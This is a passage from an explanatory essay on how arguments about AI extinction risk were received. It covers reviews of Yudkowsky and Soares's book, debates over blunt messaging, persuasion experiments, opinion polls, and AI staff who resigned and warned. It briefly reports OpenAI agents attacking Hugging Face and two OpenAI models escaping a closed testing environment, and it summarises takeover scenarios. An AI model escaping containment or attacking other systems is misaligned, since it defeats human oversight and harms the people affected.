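The ranking is also weaker evidence about the general public than it seems, because some of the early sales came from people who already agreed with the book. Yudkowsky and Soares had asked people who planned to buy it to order early to help it onto the bestseller lists, as Aaronson told his readers in a piece also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advised that orders of around ten copies were fine but that the lists could penalise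 bulk orders of more than fifty.

The book's endorsers were harder to dismiss as a single circle. MIRI listed the Nobel-winning economist Ben Bernanke, the biologist George Church, a retired three-star general and a former nuclear security adviser to President Obama. Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon also spoke in its favor. Penguin's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) quotes the actor Stephen Fry calling it the best book he had read on the subject. A reader who distrusted effective altruists, Silicon Valley, the left or the right could find an endorser from outside that group. Few of the famous names were AI researchers, though Bengio was one. Endorsers also did not necessarily agree with the book. Bruce Schneier gave it a blurb, although in 2023 he had written that he did not think AI could cause human extinction.

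### Friendly reviewers, hard reviews

MIRI said that journalists' reactions were polarised, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it. Some of the most detailed criticism came from people who also worry about catastrophic AI risk.

Alexander would recommend the book to ordinary people as an introduction, but he disliked the Sable story, which depends on a new technique that suddenly makes Sable much cleverer. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares should have argued that such a jump is likely, or left it out if they didn't think so. He thought each new twist gave the reader another chance to decide that it all sounded crazy. He also thought the pair were still answering objections from about 2005, such as that nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet. Companies now routinely connect their AIs to the internet. Alexander preferred the quieter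 approach of *AI 2027*, which he had helped to write.

Kelsey Piper, who had written Vox's explainer in 2018, reviewed the book for The Argument, in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* She counted five premises. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for three of them at length:

- A superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to.
- It would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect.
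- Every existing plan to prevent this will fail.

They barely argue for the other two, although the conclusion needs them:

- Nobody can build a superintelligence in the near future without giving it long-term goals of its own.
- It makes no sense to wait for more warning signs.

Piper thought most intelligent disagreement was about whether a superintelligence has to have its own goals. In her view, people who aren't scared mostly imagine a much better ChatGPT that answers questions and wants nothing, rather than a rebellious machine that its builders outsmart. She found the book convincing on what a superintelligence could do, though she preferred her own comparison. People who planned to trick a superintelligence would do no better than her young children, who try to deceive her without knowing what gives them away, such as the superglue on the floor and all over a five-year-old's hands.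 But the book left her as uncertain as before about whether anyone can shape what an AI wants. She wished the pair had "hired a better editor", but agreed that companies should not be trying to build superintelligence.

Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, was harsher in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine *Asterisk*. She recommended reading Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead of the book. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one real attempt at controlling a superintelligence. Collier argued that this makes sense if AI leaps from harmless to unstoppable, but that if it improves gradually, people can study weaker systems and learn from their mistakes. The book gives the idea of a sudden leap only two sentences, in its introduction. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on it, and Collier didn't believe him. She added that the pair give one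 reason to expect alien goals as the fact that engineers grow modern AI, but that Yudkowsky had already reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to build AI by hand.

Those posts run to more than a million words. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* came from someone who had wanted a simple, clear version of Yudkowsky's case and mostly found it in the book. Collier herself wrote that the book was not for people like her and that she couldn't guess whether newcomers would find it convincing. An argument can persuade general readers despite a gap that specialists notice at once, which benefits the writer but not obviously those readers.

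### Reviewers who rejected the thesis

The AI company Mechanize chose to criticize the book because it was the closest thing to a standard case for doom. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces the reply, in which the company accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of making a claim that no evidence could count against. Mechanize has an obvious interest in the dispute, since by its own account its critics say its work will destroy the world.

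Collier's point about 2006 gives the charge some support. If hand-built AI and grown AI would both kill everyone, it is hard to say what Yudkowsky could have learned since then that would have reassured him. He and Soares could answer that a conclusion is stronger when it doesn't depend on one technology. But the only test they can offer is building the machine, which they expect would kill everyone. *AI 2027* is easier to check because it gives dates for the events in its scenario, so readers can compare them with what happens.

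Another difficulty is that the book gives no dates. According to a review in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Yudkowsky and Soares give three main reasons for expecting superintelligence at some point: company executives are trying to build it, AI could take over AI research, and no law of physics rules it out. A sceptic can accept all three and still think superintelligence is a century away, in which case an immediate worldwide halt looks like a very large sacrifice.

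### Should a speaker be blunt?

Soares had explained the thinking behind the title in mid-2025, in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. People are good at reading social cues, he argued, so someone who seems ashamed of fearing extinction encourages listeners to treat the fear as shameful. By courage he meant stating the real worry plainly, which people can do politely. He described a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered that superintelligence wiping us out was a much bigger worry, and might start to happen within three years.

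If the guests privately agreed with the official, this was an example of pluralistic ignorance. But this was only one dinner, and Soares could not share all the details.

Soares's firmer evidence came from asking people to endorse the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. Almost all the well-known people they could reach through friends of friends reacted well, and most wrote an endorsement. Cold emails to celebrities got few replies. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book privately. When Soares wrote, none of the members of Congress who had praised it privately would endorse it in public, so the subject was still socially risky for them. MIRI later reported that several members of Congress had said the book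 influenced their thinking.

The response was impressive for a book with such a title, but it came from a small number of people the pair had chosen, and some had reason to please a mutual friend. Soares admitted that the attempt to keep a table of requests "devolved into chaos". Nobody showed the same people a milder book, so the endorsements can't show that bluntness won them over.

Soares also disagreed with a friend about SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Legislators weakened it and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped to draft it, thought that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares thought the bill was already too mild. He argued that someone who really believed everyone was going to die would not ask for annual reports, so politicians assumed the bill was about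 something else, such as protecting big companies from competition. He conceded that the veto fitted both views. One reader replied that a tougher bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. The same reader thought opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable, in which case blunt speakers may have been taking credit for a change they did little to cause.

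Other objections concerned manner. One commenter wrote that a speaker who treats a contested belief as obvious makes listeners wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and leaves them no comfortable way to disagree. After this commenter once gave a talk meant to invite argument, an audience member wrote a blog post criticising him for presenting strange beliefs as if they were obvious. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to pretend, and accepted that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash. Yudkowsky was less worried about this. "Will some people be turned off? Maybe," he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, adding that someone had to say what was happening.

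Older advice in the same community favored the opposite approach. In 2014 Peter Wildeford, who was active in effective altruism, wrote that each person has a limited number of "weirdness points", because others will tolerate only so much strangeness from one person. He advised anyone promoting an unusual idea to dress normally, keep quiet about their other unusual ideas, and consider asking for a more ordinary policy that is almost as good. Alexander joked that one person at MIRI could not be persuaded to stop wearing a sparkly top hat in public. By Wildeford's reasoning, the hat would make people less willing to hear the argument.

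Part of this advice is compatible with Soares's. A person could give up the hat and every other eccentric opinion and still say plainly that AI may kill everyone. They disagree about asking for the almost-as-good policy, which Wildeford considered sensible and Soares suspicious. Wildeford's points are a metaphor, and he didn't measure how quickly anyone runs out of them. The evidence for bluntness is mostly anecdotal too, apart from a survey at a talk Soares gave at Harvard. Alexander noticed that the blunt and moderate camps both hold their positions sincerely, and both also happen to believe their own message is better public relations. Piper had no idea which camp was right about the public.

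### Jobs and children first

The moderates at least had a test with numbers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argued that campaigners should stop leading with extinction and talk about harms people can already picture. Like the moderates, they wanted policies that would also reduce the catastrophic risks. They gave three psychological reasons why extinction makes a poor opening:

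- People avoid reminders of death and cling to the views they already have, so a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may get attention and then a quick dismissal.
- People underestimate exponential growth, which makes a scenario like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic.
- People engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

They then surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs ranked first on average, children also did very well, and existential risk ranked last.

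The method shows which messages people prefer, but not whether a losing message was weak or only weaker than the rest. Nobody in the study had to sign a petition or call a politician. Each theme had only three messages, and mental health scored badly largely because of one sentence about an AI therapist. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in their own results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. A one-line message is also a poor stand-in for a book or a long story meant to make a strange idea less strange by explaining it.

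Their other evidence is more mixed than their advice. People rarely searched the web for "AI extinction", even after the warnings of 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after confiding in chatbots. That suggests a concrete tragedy can move people in a way a forecast does not. But in focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely saw this as a political issue, and thought it was up to them to retrain. And a fictional catastrophe has affected public opinion on an existential threat before, in *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers then could still remember, or had learned about, bombed cities, which may be right but explains only one case that doesn't fit their argument.

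Using fears about jobs to win support also carries a risk that Soares would recognise. Voters who are angry about unemployment may get laws about unemployment, which a company could obey while training a superintelligence.

### The quiet months

*Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) introduced a podcast interview with Soares in March 2026. The host recalled the pause letter and the famous scientists who had toured the world giving warnings, and wrote, "And then: we moved on." People had started using AI for work, for school and to plan their children's birthday parties. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, part of an *MIT Technology Review* series on correcting hype, had also called it "a weird time to be an AI doomer". In it, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Kokotajlo all explained why they were still worried.

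MIRI had given nearly the opposite account in December 2025. It said mainstream coverage of the industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence and that strangers were more aware of the problem than before. Neither MIRI nor the podcast host based their account on counts. MIRI was asking for donations and had a reason to report progress, while a podcast host has a reason to present his guest as the man who didn't move on.

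Both accounts could be partly true. Search data examined by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the public never looked up extinction much, even in 2023, and the polls they cite show about 60% of people steadily concerned about losing control of AI. The novelty may have faded, and the headlines with it, while private opinion changed little. The lull ended within months, with the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation.

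## Whether the writing persuades: experiments and polls

A few studies have tested whether the case for catastrophic AI risk persuades people, by asking them how worried they were before and after they read or heard it. On average, their level of worry changed little or not at all. In polls, as many as 73% of Americans (in September 2026) say they are worried, but polls can't show whether a book, a news story or a film made them so.

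### Half a point out of ten

In 2016 Scott Alexander had drafted a set of questions and answers about superintelligence, and wondered whether it was any better than what other people had already written. He asked the readers of Slate Star Codex to help him find out, and more than three thousand did. As Alexander (2016) explains in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, each of them read one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their birth date. The digit has nothing to do with what anyone thinks of AI, so the five groups should have started out alike. The essays were:

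- Urban's *The AI Revolution*
- Alexander's own draft
- *Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI* by Lyle Cantor, who said it was about a fifth as long as the others
- *Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Michael Cohen
- an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll on whether we live in a simulation, which had nothing to do with AI risk and served as a placebo

Alexander removed the writers' names and the original layout, and about two-thirds of readers had no idea who had written what they read. Seventy per cent said they finished reading. His main question was "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?", on a scale from 1 to 10. About half the participants answered it both before and after reading. The rest answered only afterward, so they had no earlier score to raise.

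Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points. The four essays on AI did significantly better than the placebo but did not differ significantly from one another. When Alexander asked again a month later, about two-thirds of the gain remained.

Half a point is about 6% of the scale. People in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments moved by about the same share after reading five headlines. That comparison is discouraging for anyone who has written 23,000 words on the subject, although the people in those experiments were answering a different question.

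Alexander also asked about separate steps of the argument, with answers from 1 for "very unlikely" to 10 for "very likely":

| Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People will invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| It will become superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| It will become superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligence would turn hostile | 6.4 | 6.8 |
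| A hostile superintelligence would defeat humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

These readers had more doubts about when human-level AI would arrive, and how fast it would then improve, than about whether it could defeat humans. Popular writers have spent much of their effort explaining why people couldn't just switch it off. This audience mostly didn't need convincing of that, though people new to the subject might.

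### What the half point is worth

In *AI Persuasion Experiment*, the post that recruited participants, Alexander wrote that he was trying to write a persuasive essay about AI risk and that they would read somebody's essay explaining it, so they knew what he was hoping for. One reader pointed out that people who had just read such an essay might raise their answer a little out of politeness. Alexander replied that several placebo readers hadn't realised they were the comparison group, since they had complained that they couldn't see what their essay had to do with AI. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because the placebo essay was about simulations and gave its readers no argument about AI to be polite about, whether or not they knew they were the comparison group.

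Another reader counted how many people in the published data had moved in each direction, though he didn't say on which question. Between 62% and 64% of those who read an essay on AI had become more worried or more convinced, compared with 50% of those who read the placebo. If his count is right, much of the movement came from taking part in a survey about AI, and the essays added about 13 percentage points. A third reader suspected that the arguments hardly mattered, because four very different essays had done equally well. Perhaps they worked just by making people think about the subject for an hour.

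The participants were also fans of Alexander, and one of them wondered whether the result would hold up if someone "less beloved" ran the experiment. Removing the names from the essays couldn't fix this, because everyone knew who was running it. But these readers may also have been hard to persuade, since only about 2% had never heard of the debate and 60% knew it fairly well, so most had already met the arguments and made up their minds. The 38% who knew only a little about it moved by 0.8 points, which Alexander didn't think was clearly different from 0.5.

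Of the 3,627 people who took the first survey, 35% dropped out and 2,347 took the second. Alexander estimated that the original half-point shift shrank by about 0.2 points over the month, which leaves about 0.3. The dropouts make that later figure doubtful. If the people who came back kept 0.3 points and the others kept nothing, the true average would be about 0.2. Dropout can't explain the original shift, which appeared within a single sitting. The essays probably had a small effect, but it is hard to say how much of it lasted.

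Readers' opinions of the essays were a poor guide to how well they persuaded. Several commenters called Cantor's essay dry, and one said Urban's was the worst because its graphs had no units. Urban's still did about as well as the others, although by the reader's count it put off slightly more people, 7% against 4% or 5%. Acknowledging that he might be reading too much into noise, Alexander concluded that people might as well send their friends Urban's.

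### An evening at Harvard

Soares later had a chance to measure the effect of his own bluntness. On 11 March 2026 he presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, before the audience asked questions. Kestin raised objections, for example that today's language models learn from human writing and so may be better able to understand human values than earlier kinds of AI.

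*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of an anonymous survey that the audience took before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both times. The main question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. While 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times, 29 people raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

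The paper's summary gives the median (the middle person's answer), which rose from 50% to 70%. The average describes the audience better, because the way people answered makes the change in the median look much bigger. They chose from seven ranges, including 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median therefore had to stay at 50% or jump to 70%, and a few people moving up one range could make it jump.

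Newcomers moved most:

| How much they knew already | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern is plausible, since someone who has never heard an argument has more to learn from it. But the last row covers only ten people, two of whom lowered their estimate. Participants also reported their prior knowledge only after the event, when those who had just changed their minds might well have felt they had known very little.

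The study has no control group, and the paper doesn't list this among its limitations. The omission matters because, by one measure, half of Alexander's placebo readers became more worried about AI after reading about something else. A second audience that heard a talk on another subject would have helped show how much the argument itself changed people's views, and one that heard a milder talk on AI would have helped show whether bluntness made a difference.

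The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with *Everyone Dies* in the title, and before Soares spoke they put the risk at about 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience already agreed with the 22-word statement from 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys, 70% of American voters and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with it.

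Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their audience chose to come, and that people who had just heard a talk about extinction may have felt pressure to give a higher number. Both had been on stage, and one had co-written the book. The answers were anonymous, so nobody had to disappoint them in person, but the result would be more convincing if someone with no stake in it found the same thing.

### People who already have a view

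Severin Field tried something similar on people who work in AI. He emailed about 1,090 of them, mostly researchers who had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes how he randomly assigned each of them a short passage to read:

- Stuart Russell summarising the fears about alignment
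- Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*
- *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a *Wired* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention existential risk and served as the baseline

Before and after reading the passages, the experts rated nine statements from 1 to 5, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They were very slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and no passage raised concern significantly more than another. They found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing, so experts can evidently think well of an argument without changing their minds.

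The study was too small to show that the passages were equally ineffective. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the final ratings of two groups that size would have to differ by about 0.7 points to rule out chance. Comparing how much each person's rating changed is a more sensitive test, but the study could still easily have missed a difference as large as Alexander's half point, which is about 0.2 on this shorter scale.

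Field thinks many experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. Only 21% of those surveyed said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, and those who knew it were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, because someone already worried has more reason to read about the subject.

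The same survey shows how much an expert's apparent opinion depends on the statement put to them. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a risk can deserve concern and still be overstated, but people on either side could quote the survey in their favour.

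In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 forecasters, some of them specialists in particular dangers and others "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages over four months, and the organisers designed the rewards to encourage reasons that helped others forecast better. Alexander wrote in *The Extinction Tournament* that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to bring them together on good estimates, but did not. This suggests that unfamiliarity is not the main problem, since the participants were well informed and had a long time to discuss the risks.

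The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after the discussion "neither side materially moved the other's views". Each side knew that the other included capable people who had heard the same arguments, which is normally a reason to move at least partway towards their view.

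A tournament is a harder test than an essay because the sceptics can answer back. But no prize could reward accurate forecasts about human extinction in the distant future, because nobody can check them in time to pay the winner. The forecasts also closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up that the institute ran in spring 2023, with 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned, to find out why the two sides disagreed. The need for this second project suggests that the tournament had done little to resolve the disagreement.

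### "Likely" and "moderate risk"

In polls, the share of Americans who fear extinction from AI ranges from about a quarter to about three-quarters. Opinion has changed over time, but much of the spread comes from differences in what pollsters asked.

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults in October 2025 how likely various predictions, including "AI will destroy humanity", were to come true "at some point in the future". Politico asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was in a poll from 13 to 15 September 2026. By then a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had put extinction in the headlines, and the company's chief executive had called for a slower pace of AI development. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's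 *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported how many people were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

Two other polls got lower figures. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters, as reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). In an older poll, summarised in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, YouGov asked 1,110 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race.

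| Poll | Date | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument (Jain) | May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov (MarketingProfs) | Nov–Dec 2024 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Very or somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Politico (Blaze Media) | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
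| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

A person can answer three polls honestly, without changing her opinion, and be counted on different sides. Someone who agrees with Toby Ord that the chance of catastrophe is about one in ten would probably tell Politico's pollsters that the risk is moderate or significant, and be counted in the 63% who said so. Asked by Yahoo how likely it is that AI will destroy humanity, she would say "not very likely" and be counted in the 47% who think it unlikely. Quinnipiac would record her as very concerned.

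The 63% in the Politico poll combines the 37% of Americans who saw a significant risk or near certainty with the 26% who chose "moderate". Politico's summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, was that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". That is fair, but the headlines grew stronger as the story spread. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) kept close to the question. Two days later, Landymore (2026) appeared under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified. Coverage of the Yahoo poll had also overstated its result. According to the headline of Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, most Americans think AI "will destroy humanity one day", but only 20% had called this very likely and 34% somewhat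 likely.

Campaigners can also build a condition into a poll question. A poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". A person can agree with that and still expect the safeguards to work, and significant harm includes outcomes far less severe than extinction.

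Answers to the rest of the Yahoo questionnaire suggest that many people hadn't thought the matter through. A majority called each of the five predictions likely. Sixty-one per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% that it would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. At least 24% must have called both likely. The predictions had no "not sure" option, so people with no opinion had to choose a side or skip the question. Asked separately whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive or mostly negative, 47% said mostly negative, fewer than the 53% who had called humanity's destruction likely.

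Many of these answers may express dislike or unease more than a forecast. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* read the Politico poll as a reminder of how deep negative feeling about AI runs, not as a guide to what will happen. The most emphatic answers are probably closer to a real belief, and they vary less between polls. In the Yahoo poll, 20% said "very likely", and in Politico's, 17% said "almost certainly".

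### Rising, falling, rising

In May 2023, 61% of Americans told Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Comparing this with Politico's 63% three years later doesn't show whether opinion has changed, because Politico's question was about the end of humanity.

YouGov has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In 2023, the year of the pause letter and the 22-word statement, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. By the end of 2024 this had fallen to 36%, a drop too large to be sampling error. Either the warnings of 2023 had no lasting effect on the public, or something else offset their effect, such as people getting used to chatbots that did them no harm. YouGov reported that concern rose again during 2025. AI was also becoming more capable and appearing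 in the news more often, so the polls can't show how much of the rise, if any, was due to books and essays.

In a Quinnipiac University poll in late September 2026, 53% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure had hardly changed since March, despite a summer of incidents and two weeks of unusually prominent warnings. People's general opinion of AI may be less sensitive to warnings than one would expect from the headlines.

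People who worry about AI also don't necessarily accept the argument popular writers have been making. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Writers from Good to Soares have mostly warned about AI acting on its own. But the question forced a choice, and people can fear both. In a poll that September, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

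A minority of Americans think the warnings are marketing. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reports in *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* that about half of the respondents to a Politico poll thought AI executives sincerely believed what they said about the technology destroying humanity, while 26% thought the executives said it to make their products look powerful. Americans can think the executives are sincere and still distrust them, as three-quarters told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

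### From worry to votes

People who say they are worried tend to support some kind of action, but which action depends on the options they are given. When Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing and continuing the development of more advanced AI, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac University offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. Campaigners for a halt could cite the Politico poll, while campaigners for lighter regulation could cite the other two.

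Party affected support for a pause more than it affected belief in near-certain doom. Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58% of Harris voters wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. The gap may be partly because Harris voters were more likely to see a significant risk, and partly because Trump had publicly rejected a slowdown. Among all Americans, at least 15% saw a moderate or greater risk that AI would destroy humanity but did not choose a pause.

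Poll respondents can support a pause without giving anything up, however. The Argument asked voters a slightly more demanding question, which was to name their two most important issues, and 6% included AI. Of all voters, 25% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it in their top two. They made up more than 90% of those who thought extinction likely.

Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" is a little harsh. They could choose only two issues, and some worries return every week, such as affording groceries, which concerned 71% of Americans in the Yahoo poll. The Argument's poll also ended in early June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before the September warnings, so more voters may rank AI highly now. But these figures suggest that a politician who ignored extinction risk that spring had little reason to fear losing votes over it.

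People also seem to see AI as less of a danger to themselves than to society. In October 2025 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults and found that 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American. In the Yahoo poll, 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, and 32% expected a mostly negative effect on their own lives. Someone who vividly expected AI to kill everyone would presumably expect to be killed too, unless she thought it would happen after her death. More people also worry about familiar harms than about extinction. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, while 41% were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human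 race.

Even a sincere and vivid fear may not change what people do. Kuran's point was that one ordinary person can hardly affect the outcome by speaking out, and the same is true of voting or giving up a chatbot. A voter who expects disaster may still choose the candidate who promises cheaper food, because lowering food prices at least seems within a politician's power.

One of Alexander's readers found four participants in his data who had given the highest possible score to human-level AI arriving within the century, to superintelligence turning hostile, and to its defeating humanity, yet rated their concern only 1 or 2 out of 10. Another reader noticed that one of the questions had told people to assume nobody made any particular effort to prevent the disaster, so perhaps the four expected that someone else would.

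## Employees who resign and warn, 2024 to 2026

When an employee quits an AI company and says its work may kill everyone, people can judge her by what she knows and what she gave up, whereas readers of Bostrom or Urban have to judge an argument about machines that don't exist yet. Mike relied on this in *I Thought AI Extinction Risk Was Sci-Fi. Then I Read the Research*, an essay for sceptics that he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He raised the suspicion that AI specialists hype their own field, and answered that experts were "giving up their income and prestige" to warn the public.

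Giving up money to warn about AI mostly shows that an employee is sincere. Suppose one in twenty employees who fear the technology would give up valuable shares to resign and warn about it, but only one in a thousand of those who don't fear it would. Such a resignation then multiplies the odds that the employee is sincere by 50. It doesn't change the odds that she is right, unless her fear comes from something she saw at work. One resignation is also weak evidence of what the colleagues who stay believe, because a company with thousands of staff probably employs someone frightened enough to leave, whatever the rest think.

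### Kokotajlo's shares

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the company's team working on how to control superintelligent systems. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", but he did not say that AI would kill everyone. Within the month he had a similar job at Anthropic, so leaving did his career little harm.

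Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* team, had left OpenAI that April and faced a larger loss. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested shares, which they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox in May 2024, and Sam Altman replied that he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

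Mike writes that Kokotajlo "walked away from ~$2 million". The *New York Times* put the sum at about $1.7 million in June 2024, and Kokotajlo has said it was about 85% of his family's net worth. He didn't exactly walk away from it, since OpenAI withdrew the threat. But his refusal to sign was still a costly signal, because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

The agreement also made former employees' silence hard to interpret. A former employee might have said nothing because he had no complaints or because he was protecting his savings, and in either case he could not mention the agreement. Embarrassment may have kept researchers quiet in the 2010s, but now a company was giving people a financial reason to stay quiet.

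On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to do four things:

- stop making and enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body
- support a culture of open criticism
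- not retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed

The thirteen signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and that many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Their anonymity is better evidence that people feared for their careers than most of the testimony about earlier years, because these six were acting on the fear at the time.

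### Eleven hundred names

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". He blamed a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, and said he hoped to study poetry. He did not specify in his letter what Anthropic was doing wrong.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and that the letter came after two OpenAI models escaped from a closed testing environment. Few such people had signed the 2023 pause letter.

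An ordinary employee risked very little by signing a list that already included the bosses. That probably helped the organisers collect so many names, but it also made each signature weaker evidence of conviction. The signatories kept their jobs and shares, and nobody promised to stop work.

### Coxon's thread

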